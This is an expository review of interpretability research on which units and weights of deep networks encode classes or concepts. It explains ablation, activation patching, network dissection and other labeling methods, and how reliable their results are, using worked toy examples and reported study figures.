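# Which weights of a deep network encode which classes or features: the methods, the evidence and its reliability

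## What it means for weights to encode a class

A deep neural network's behavior depends on a very large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them using examples until the network gives good answers. The trained weights have no labels, so someone studying a network that recognizes animals may want to know which of its millions of weights encode cats. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, look at what makes a part of the network active, switch the part off, estimate its contribution to an output, or split the weights into simpler pieces. These methods often disagree, partly because "these weights encode cats" can mean several different things.

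### Layers, units and weights

An image network passes the brightness values of the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation. The unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit's incoming weights form one row, called the neuron row, in the layer's table of weights.

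In a convolutional network, which is designed for images, a filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. This produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Researchers usually count the filter and its whole map (also called a channel) as one unit. Current language models are built on transformers, which combine attention heads with MLP blocks. Attention heads carry information from one word to another, and MLP blocks are layers of ordinary units.

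The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class. Each unit's activation is the score for its class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. If a dog score equals half the activation of some unit, its gradient with respect to that activation is 0.5, so raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05. Training computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every weight, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Attribution methods use the same calculation after training to estimate which parts mattered for an answer.

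A class is one of the answers the network can give. A concept is a property of inputs that people can describe, such as "snow", and it need not be a class. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, although it had no class for snow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units that people have no name for, which a search starting from a list of named concepts can't find.

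### Five claims and a network of four units

"This part encodes class A" can stand for any of the following.

- The part responds to A: its activation is different, usually higher, on images of A than on other images. The size of the difference is its class selectivity.
- The part is necessary for A: if someone removes it, the network no longer recognizes A. Researchers call the removal ablation, and usually carry it out by setting the part's output or its weights to zero.
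- The part is sufficient for A: the network still recognizes A when everything else is gone.
- The part is specific to A: its removal harms A and little else, and harms A more than the removal of a random part of the same size does.
- The part is unique: it is the only place where the network stores A.

Freiesleben holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it also removes the concept's contribution to the prediction.

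All five differ in a very small network with four hidden units, h1 to h4, and two classes, cat and dog. All four activations are 1 on cat images, while on dog images h4 is 1 and the others are 0. The cat score is h2 + h3, the dog score is 0.5 times h4, and neither score uses h1.

| Units removed | Cat image: cat score, dog score | Dog image: cat score, dog score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
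| h1 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| h2 (or h3) | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| h2 and h3 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| h4 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| all except h2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| all except h4 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

Unit h1 detects cats perfectly, but the network doesn't use it. Removing either h2 or h3 alone changes no answer, but removing both makes the network classify every cat as a dog. So either unit is sufficient for recognizing cats, and neither is necessary on its own, but the pair is. The pair is also specific to cats, because the network still recognizes dogs without it, and removing any of the other five pairs doesn't cause cats to be misclassified. Unit h4 responds identically to both classes, so a selectivity score would rate it as uninformative, but only the correct classification of dogs depends on it. Removing h4 leaves the two class scores tied at zero for a dog image and widens the margin by which cats are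 classified correctly.

In the last row of the table, the network with h4 alone still classifies dog images as dogs, so h4 is sufficient for dogs by the definition above. But the network also classifies cat images as dogs, which a sufficiency test that uses only images of the target class would miss.

### The same gaps in trained networks

Units like h1 do occur in practice. Switching off a unit in a finished network shows only what happens to a network whose training relied on that unit, so Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty that discouraged class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a related result in language models. The same components consistently ranked among the most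 important across Boolean-logic questions, but removing them reduced accuracy hardly more than removing a random set.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain how part of a network can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or the reverse. Activation patching means saving an activation while the network processes one input and pasting it into a run on another. If two parts form an OR gate, either one is enough, so pasting in one good part restores the behavior, while corrupting one part changes nothing. In an AND gate, the output needs both parts, so corrupting either one breaks the behavior, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Units h2 and h3 form an OR gate, since pasting h2 from a cat run into a dog run gives a cat score of 1 and a dog score of 0.5. If the dog weight is changed from 0.5 to 1.5, the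 network still gets both classes right, but removing h2 from a cat run leaves a cat score of 1 and a dog score of 1.5, and pasting h2 into a dog run no longer flips the answer. The two units now form an AND gate, and h2 has become necessary for cats even though no weight in the cat score has changed.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that, in an idealized model, the success of a patch and the damage from an ablation depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other without further assumptions. A part can flip a decision when pasted in even though no single removal would flip it.

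The word "sufficient" also covers two different experiments. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, sets every component to zero except the suspected ones and checks whether the behavior survives, which is the sense defined above. Heimersheim and Nanda call activations sufficient if pasting them in restores the behavior while the rest of the network stays in place. The two tests agree about h2 but not about h4, which passes the first for dogs and fails the second. The second test, called patching, finds only parts that carry a difference between the two inputs. The activation of h4 is the same on both kinds of image, so pasting it from a dog run into a cat run changes nothing.

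A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, so specificity needs a separate experiment. Li and Subramani looked for the circuit, or connected set of parts, responsible for each of six tasks in five language models. To measure a circuit's necessity, they compared removing it with removing a random set of parts of the same size and type, as a control. Necessity is the accuracy left after removing the random set, minus the accuracy left after removing the circuit, divided by the original accuracy. If a model scores 80 percent, and falls to 70 without the random set and to 20 without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 50/80, or about 0.63. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks generally passed this test, but they were not specific, because they were largely important to the other tasks too. Removing a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage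 points more than removing another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more with a second way of choosing the parts. For circuits made of single units, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

Uniqueness is the hardest of the five to establish, because it requires ruling out every alternative. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a successful patch does not show that the patched part is necessary or unique, though researchers often describe it as "the" mechanism. They compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the experiments behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, which seems fair given how ambiguous a verb like "encodes" is.

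### Polysemantic units, superposition and redundancy

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a channel in an image classifier that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A channel that matters for two breeds of dog would not count, since the breeds share a concept. The researchers distinguished these cases by checking which channels in the previous layer drove the response. For clocks and cauliflowers these were largely different, so the researchers could sort the incoming weights and split such channels in two. On average, each new channel responded to its own class slightly more strongly than the original had, and hardly at all to the other class. Deleting the whole channel to remove clocks therefore risks impairing recognition of cauliflowers,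 but the individual weights may still separate the concepts that the unit combines. Polysemantic units complicate labeling methods such as network dissection, which match each unit with the concept it best fits.

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one number stores two features. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. This fails only when both features occur together, which happens in 1 in 400 inputs if each is independently present in 5 percent of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements on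 their own. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Large models may do the same, but this is less certain. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic units also appear without crowding when two features lie at right angles to each other but diagonally to the units. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers should exhaust single units as an option before turning to more elaborate alternatives.

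Crowding can affect the connections as well, so a large weight is not evidence that the network makes good use of it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note, calculates the direct effect of each interpretable part of a small model on every other. On the direct path from input to output, the strongest connection from the word fragment "IN" promotes the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. Removing the 70 percent of the model's connections with the least effect on the output did almost no harm to its performance.

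Redundancy means that several sets of parts can each produce the same behavior, as h2 and h3 do. Some spare parts only start working when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a language model that completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers switched off an attention head that supplies the name, a backup head took over. Such backups tend to be partial. In one study they made up about 70 percent of the loss, so removing the original part revealed only about 30 percent of its contribution. Li and Subramani found in 2026 that removing the single-unit circuit for this kind of sentence left accuracy unchanged. Either redundancy or a method that picked the wrong units could explain that result.

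### Comparing two lists of parts

Researchers mostly use two measures to check whether two methods, or two runs of one method, pick the same parts. The first, Jaccard overlap, is the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one method picks h1, h2 and h3 and another picks h2, h3 and h4, they share two of the four parts picked, so the overlap is 0.5. Two lists of ten that share five parts score only 5/15, or 0.33. Two random sets, each containing a tenth of a network's units, score about 0.05.

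Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of parts and d is the difference between a part's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one run ranks four units a, b, c, d and another ranks them a, c, b, d. Two units differ by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the second ranking were b, a, c, d. But the top two units have a Jaccard overlap of 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Two runs can therefore have a high rank correlation and still disagree about which units to cut.

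Li and Subramani compared two methods of scoring a network's parts. The two sets of scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, or by 0.16 when the circuits were made of single units. With one of the methods, the head-and-block circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

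### What deletion and reuse require

Which of the five claims someone needs depends on what they plan to do. A monitor that flags cat images needs only a part that responds to cats, so the unused h1 would work. Deleting a class, or a fact from a language model, requires more. The deleted set has to be necessary, so in a redundant network it must include every copy and backup. It also has to be specific, or deleting it will damage other abilities. It doesn't have to be able to do the job alone. In the four-unit network, removing h2 would look like a careful deletion of cats, but the network would still recognize them.

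A module is a small piece of the network, cut out to recognize one class by itself. It must be sufficient for that task and reject images of other classes, but it need not be necessary or unique. Unit h2 makes a good cat module even though the network can do without it. Unit h4 makes a bad dog module, even though the network needs it to recognize dogs, because it outputs "dog" for every image. Together, the two units classify both cats and dogs correctly. Joshi and colleagues make a similar but more general distinction: classification requires only recovering features up to a mixture that keeps the classes separable, whereas editing knowledge requires recovering the individual elements. Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when both use the same list of weights.

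## Labeling units by what activates them

To find out what a unit does, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and name what they have in common, for example "airplane". Such a label is a claim that the unit responds to a concept, the easiest of the five claims to test. Programs can now label thousands of units in minutes, but the labels depend heavily on which images the program uses and how it scores a match.

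### Network dissection

The standard procedure comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), an updated version has these steps:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position. The map from a late layer is coarser than the image, so enlarge it to a higher resolution.
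2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1 percent of all positions in all images. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region.
3. Mark where each concept appears in the same images, using a segmentation model, which is a separate network that outlines airplanes, heads, grass and so on.
4. For each concept, compute how well its region matches the unit's active region.
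5. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept.

The measure in step 4 is intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard overlap applied to regions of images. For a unit u and a concept c,

IoU(u, c) = P(c is present and u is above its threshold) / P(c is present or u is above its threshold),

where the probabilities run over all positions in all images. Suppose the images have a million positions in total. The unit is active at 10,000 of them, airplanes cover 5,000, and 3,000 belong to both regions. The union then has 12,000 positions and the IoU is 0.25.

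Because every unit is active at 1 percent of positions, the score also depends on how common a concept is. If sky covers 20 percent of positions, no unit can score above 0.05 for sky, even one that is active only on sky.

Bau and colleagues applied the 2020 version to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They compared each unit with 1,825 concepts and counted a match only if the IoU was at least 4 percent. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25).

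The training data had no object labels, yet unit 150 became an airplane detector, presumably because airplanes help identify scenes such as runways and hangars. Its IoU with airplanes was 9.0 percent. Bau and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet, whose 1,000 image classes include two kinds of airplane. They classified images as airplanes or not by applying a single threshold to the unit's activation, and achieved a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on other images, so random guessing would give 50 percent.

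That is impressive for one unit that nobody trained for the task, but calling it a "detector" is generous. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, it would flag about 146 images in a set with one image from each of the 1,000 classes, and fewer than two of those would be airplanes.

### Why single units?

A network does not obviously need to represent each concept in a single unit, because the next layer can use any weighted mixture of the units' activations. Suppose one unit responds to lamps and another to dogs. If we replaced them with two mixtures, (lamp + dog)/√2 and (lamp − dog)/√2, and adjusted the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, the network's outputs would stay the same, but neither new unit would match lamps or dogs alone.

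In 2017 Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, replacing each unit with a random mixture of units. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. If nameable concepts lay equally in all directions, the rotation would not have changed the count. Trained units therefore match concepts much more often than random mixtures do, which is a good reason to label units. But the rotated network classifies exactly as well, so its accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment. The test also did not check whether carefully chosen mixtures would match concepts better than units do.

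Freiesleben accepts that the alignment isn't random but finds it weak. Even the best match among the examples in the 2017 paper has an IoU of only about 0.3, and he found no explanation for the cut-off of 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units exceed the cut-off. About three quarters of the concepts match no unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". Bau and colleagues had reported that other cut-offs left the ranking of networks unchanged, which helps in comparing networks but not in deciding whether a particular unit detects airplanes. The number of matching units is a bigger problem for deletion than the cut-off, since removing the best airplane unit would leave up to 36 others.

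His main objection is that a high IoU doesn't show what the unit contributes to the prediction, which is why Bau and colleagues also removed units in their 2020 study.

### Labels without segmentations

Network dissection can only choose from a fixed list of concepts, and it requires images labeled with where each concept appears. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs that can score how well any text fits any image. The method scores every image against every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word that best fits the 100 images with the highest activations, penalizing words that would also fit many other units.

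Units in a classifier's last layer make a good test of labeling methods, because the right label for each unit is the name of its class. On 267 such units, CLIP-Dissect chose exactly the right label for 58 percent and network dissection for 44 percent, although only network dissection used human annotations. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, taking 4 minutes to label five layers of ResNet-50, compared with over 4 hours for network dissection.

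Oikarinen and Weng also used the labels to study weights. In the last layer of ResNet-50, which has about 2 million weights, units connected by larger weights tended to have more similar labels. The correlation was only 0.12, or 0.26 for the 50,000 largest weights. A large weight into the "cat" output is therefore only weak evidence that the unit below it responds to something cat-like.

More recent methods use a language model to write the label. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program measures how strongly they activate the unit. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better concept. After ten rounds, it tries a broader concept that covers the best ones. One unit was first labeled "pool table", but weightlifting activated it more strongly in later rounds, and the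 language model finally proposed "physical exercise". On average, 25 percent of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabulary.

Bills and colleagues had already applied the same idea to language models in 2023, using GPT-4 to label about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. They scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the unit's activations from it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the highest-scoring labels. The units were active on only 64 percent of the inputs that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only half of the inputs on which the units were active.

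Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the model uses these units as their labels suggest. For example, if a unit labeled "years" encodes the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about another year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no evidence of such effects.

### Scoring a label

Bad labels could get such high scores because Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten pieces of text, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Five random texts will rarely include "2001", so the mistake usually goes unnoticed.

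*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring labels. To illustrate the problem, it uses six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active on the three pets. Recall is the share of the unit's active images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
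|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, the label "animal" is too broad but scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" is too narrow but scores as well as "pet" on precision. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above both. Researchers often check a label by showing people the unit's top images and asking whether the label fits, but this measures only recall, so it favors labels that are too broad.

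The researchers turned this into two tests. In one, they randomly removed half of a correct concept's labels. In the other, they added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A good measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

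Most of the others failed because of rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1 image in 1,000, doubling the number of images labeled with it lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999, because accuracy also counts all the images without the concept. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

LINE's main benchmark measures how often a unit responds more strongly to pictures generated from its label than to other images. LINE averages 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that benchmarks based on generated images favor labels that are too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation between a unit's activation on an image and how well the image fits the label according to another model. Correlation passes both tests, but LINE's highest average correlation for any network was 0.08, and none of the three competing methods reached 0.1. The other model's judgments are noisy, which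 lowers these correlations, but the labels clearly leave most of a unit's behavior unexplained.

Most labeling methods use only a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much this changed the network's performance on each image. The 0.2 percent of images that activated a unit most, the share CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5 percent of the unit's total effect. The top 10 percent accounted for 31 percent.

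A unit can also respond to different things at high and low activations. One unit responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so its top images alone would not reveal that it is polysemantic. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore have human raters judge labels on inputs from a unit's full range of activations (*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, 2025).

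### How many images a label needs

Even a good measure, when computed on a limited number of images, only estimates the score it would give on an unlimited supply of similar images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far the estimate can be from that true score.

The simplest case is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, because both are present or both absent. For a single concept and n independent images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), except with a probability of at most δ. But a labeling program compares many concepts and picks the winner, which may have won by luck. To cover all |C| concepts at once, Yan and colleagues divide δ by |C|, which gives

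r = √(ln(2|C|/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is ln(40,000), or about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives an error of about 0.023. The true score of the chosen label is then at most 0.046 (twice the error) below that of the best concept on the list. Lengthening the list to 20,000 concepts raises the error only to 0.026.

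IoU depends only on images where the unit is active or the concept is present. If each occurs in 1 percent of the 10,000 images, at most 200 images are relevant. The error is then √(10.6/400), or about 0.16, which is four times network dissection's cut-off of 0.04 and well above the airplane unit's score of 0.09. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 13,000 relevant images, or about 660,000 images in total.

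Switching to accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy has a smaller error because it counts thousands of images in which the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. For a unit active on 1 percent of images, a label that applies to no images has an accuracy of 0.99.

The bound describes the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. It doesn't account for overlap between concepts such as "dog" and "pet", which makes it looser than it could be, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also doesn't apply directly to network dissection, which counts positions within images rather than whole images. This gives many more observations, but neighboring positions aren't independent. The bound is more useful for identifying which labels to distrust, those for rare concepts, than for estimating how many are wrong.

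### Do the labels stay the same?

Yan and colleagues also measured stability directly with the bootstrap. They drew 100 random sets of images from the original set, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed. They labeled the units using each set and counted how often each label came up. The table gives the average share of runs that produced a unit's most frequent label and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90 percent of runs. ViT-B/16 is a transformer for images, and ConvNeXt-Base is a newer convolutional network.

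| Network | Network dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% (2.08) | 66.9% (3.11) |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% (1.34) | 51.2% (5.93) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% (6.99) | 53.7% (5.61) |

Network dissection labels units quite consistently across runs on two of the networks, but on ConvNeXt-Base a unit's most frequent label appears in little more than a quarter of runs. Some of the competing labels may be near-synonyms, which would make the disagreement less serious than it looks.

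Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of likely labels instead of one, and prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is among the candidate labels and beats every other one by a clear margin. It also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all draw on the same original images. If those images are misleading, every run can produce the same wrong label.

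Using a different collection of images can change the labels completely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used network dissection to label 123 units of one scene classifier twice, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. For 60 of the units, the two labels were very different. One unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which is evidence against the explanation that the units are polysemantic and each collection revealed one of their concepts. The labels may differ partly because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's.

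*CLIP-Dissect* shows the same dependence on the choice of images for units whose correct labels are known. Choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the program correctly labeled 95 percent of ResNet-50's last-layer units when it used ImageNet images, 70.5 percent when it used the images that network dissection uses, and 46.2 percent when it used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. It is therefore best to use images similar to the network's training images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

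Someone can also change the labels on purpose by altering the images instead of the network. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added faint random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the noise changed about 6 percent of the labels from network dissection and 29 percent of those from MILAN, which writes a caption for the images that activate a unit most.

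They then designed the changes to weaken a unit's response to its current concept and strengthen its response to another. Altering fewer than 10 percent of the images, by amounts too small to see, changed the network dissection labels of more than 80 percent of the units in the higher layers. In one case, they changed a unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of 63,296 images. If a company supplied the images for its own audit, it could use such changes to mislead an auditor looking for units that respond to skin color. Checking the network's accuracy on those images might not reveal the changes, since accuracy fell by less than 2 percent when Srivastava and colleagues made the same change to MILAN's label.

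## Switching units off and seeing which classes suffer

A label such as "airplane" describes what makes a unit active. To test whether the network depends on the unit, researchers switch it off and check which answers get worse. This is the most direct test of whether a part is necessary and specific, but the result varies with how researchers remove the unit and which accuracy they measure. In 2018, two groups removed single units from image classifiers in much the same way and reached nearly opposite conclusions about units that respond mainly to one class.

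### What takes the unit's place

The next layer still needs a number from the missing unit, so the experimenter has to choose one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several options, including these:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation copies it from another input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation sets it to whichever constant harms the network's performance least.

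Setting a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias to zero has the same effect as zero ablation.

The choice can even determine which class seems to suffer. In the four-unit network from the first section, h2 and h3 are both 1 on cat images and 0 on dog images. If half the images show cats, each unit has a mean of 0.5. Once both units have a replacement value, the network computes the same scores for every image:

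| Replacement for h2 and h3 | Cat score | Dog score | Answer for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0.5 | dog |
| mean | 1 | 0.5 | cat |
| values from a random cat image | 2 | 0.5 | cat |
| values from a random dog image | 0 | 0.5 | dog |

When the units' outputs are replaced with zeros, the network gets every cat wrong, and when they are replaced with their means, it gets every dog wrong. Either way, it can no longer tell cats from dogs, and the replacement value only determines which answer it gives by default. Accuracy on cat images alone would therefore be misleading, whereas balanced accuracy is 50 percent in every row.

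Zero ablation also removes more than mean ablation does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average, μ, and a part that varies with the input, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Unit h4 is always 1, so its δ is zero. Mean ablation therefore doesn't change it, but zero ablation leaves dog images with tied scores.

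*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation because they keep whatever is constant across the inputs, such as general grammar processing, and so isolate the task under study. That makes sense for explaining a behavior. But deleting a class by setting weights to zero also removes the constant part, so zero ablation matches it more closely.

### One unit or many, one class or all

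Removing one unit at a time misses redundancy, as with h2 and h3. Removing many at once can do damage simply because so much is missing, so the experiment needs a random set of the same size for comparison.

Some researchers retrain the network after removing units. Bau and colleagues note that networks compressed this way can recover their overall accuracy even after losing many units. This recovery shows that a network can learn to work without those units, but not whether it used them before. To find which units a class depends on, experimenters should therefore keep the remaining weights fixed.

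Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class. If a test set has 365 equally common classes and a network stops recognizing only one of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points.

Finally, the experimenter should rank the units on one set of images and measure the damage on another. Even if no unit mattered to a class, some removals would lower accuracy on that class by chance in a small sample. If the experimenter picked the 20 units whose removal lowered accuracy the most and tested them on the same images, those chance drops would be mistaken for evidence that the units matter.

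### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favorite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

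Morcos and colleagues then removed units from three networks and measured how much the error on test images grew. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing other units. They concluded that selective units might even be bad for a network, and that studying networks by looking at such units may mislead researchers.

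They acknowledged that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. A different measure, which counts that information, gave similar results. But they had measured damage over all classes together.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit changes accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. These results are consistent because an average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a net total of about 73 points, and these two scenes account for 38 of them.

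The bed unit is one of many whose removal hurts a particular class. More than half of the units in that layer each lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. The largest of 365 changes will always look impressive, so these losses need a comparison. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer, as in the earlier labeling experiment, and removed the resulting mixtures of units one at a time. The largest class losses were smaller than with real units.

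Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but it did more damage to the worst-hit class. Selectivity is less reliable for predicting which class that will be. They trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from a unit's selectivity for each class, and it was right for 38 percent of the units in two other copies of the network. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but someone who relied on it to delete a class would usually choose the wrong unit.

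Freiesleben finds this evidence unconvincing. He puts the average loss in class performance at around 8 percent and regards the 50-point loss as an extreme case. He expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. But small losses can add up. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most damaging units for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. They chose units by how much damage removal caused, not by label, so Freiesleben could still be right about the 37 airplane units.

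### Training networks without selective units

To test whether networks have to learn selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used the selectivity penalty mentioned in the first section. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The penalty had these effects:

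| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | fell by about 1 point |

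Rewarding selectivity was harmful even at the smallest setting, and a strong reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25 percent.

The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single units to mixtures of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixture in each layer. Its selectivity generally fell as well, but hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. That exception is expected, because a network that classifies correctly has to separate the classes somewhere before its output.

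These results don't contradict Zhou and colleagues. A network can learn to recognize bedrooms without a bed unit, but if it has learned to rely on one, removing that unit still makes it get bedrooms wrong. The latter case applies to deleting a class from a finished network.

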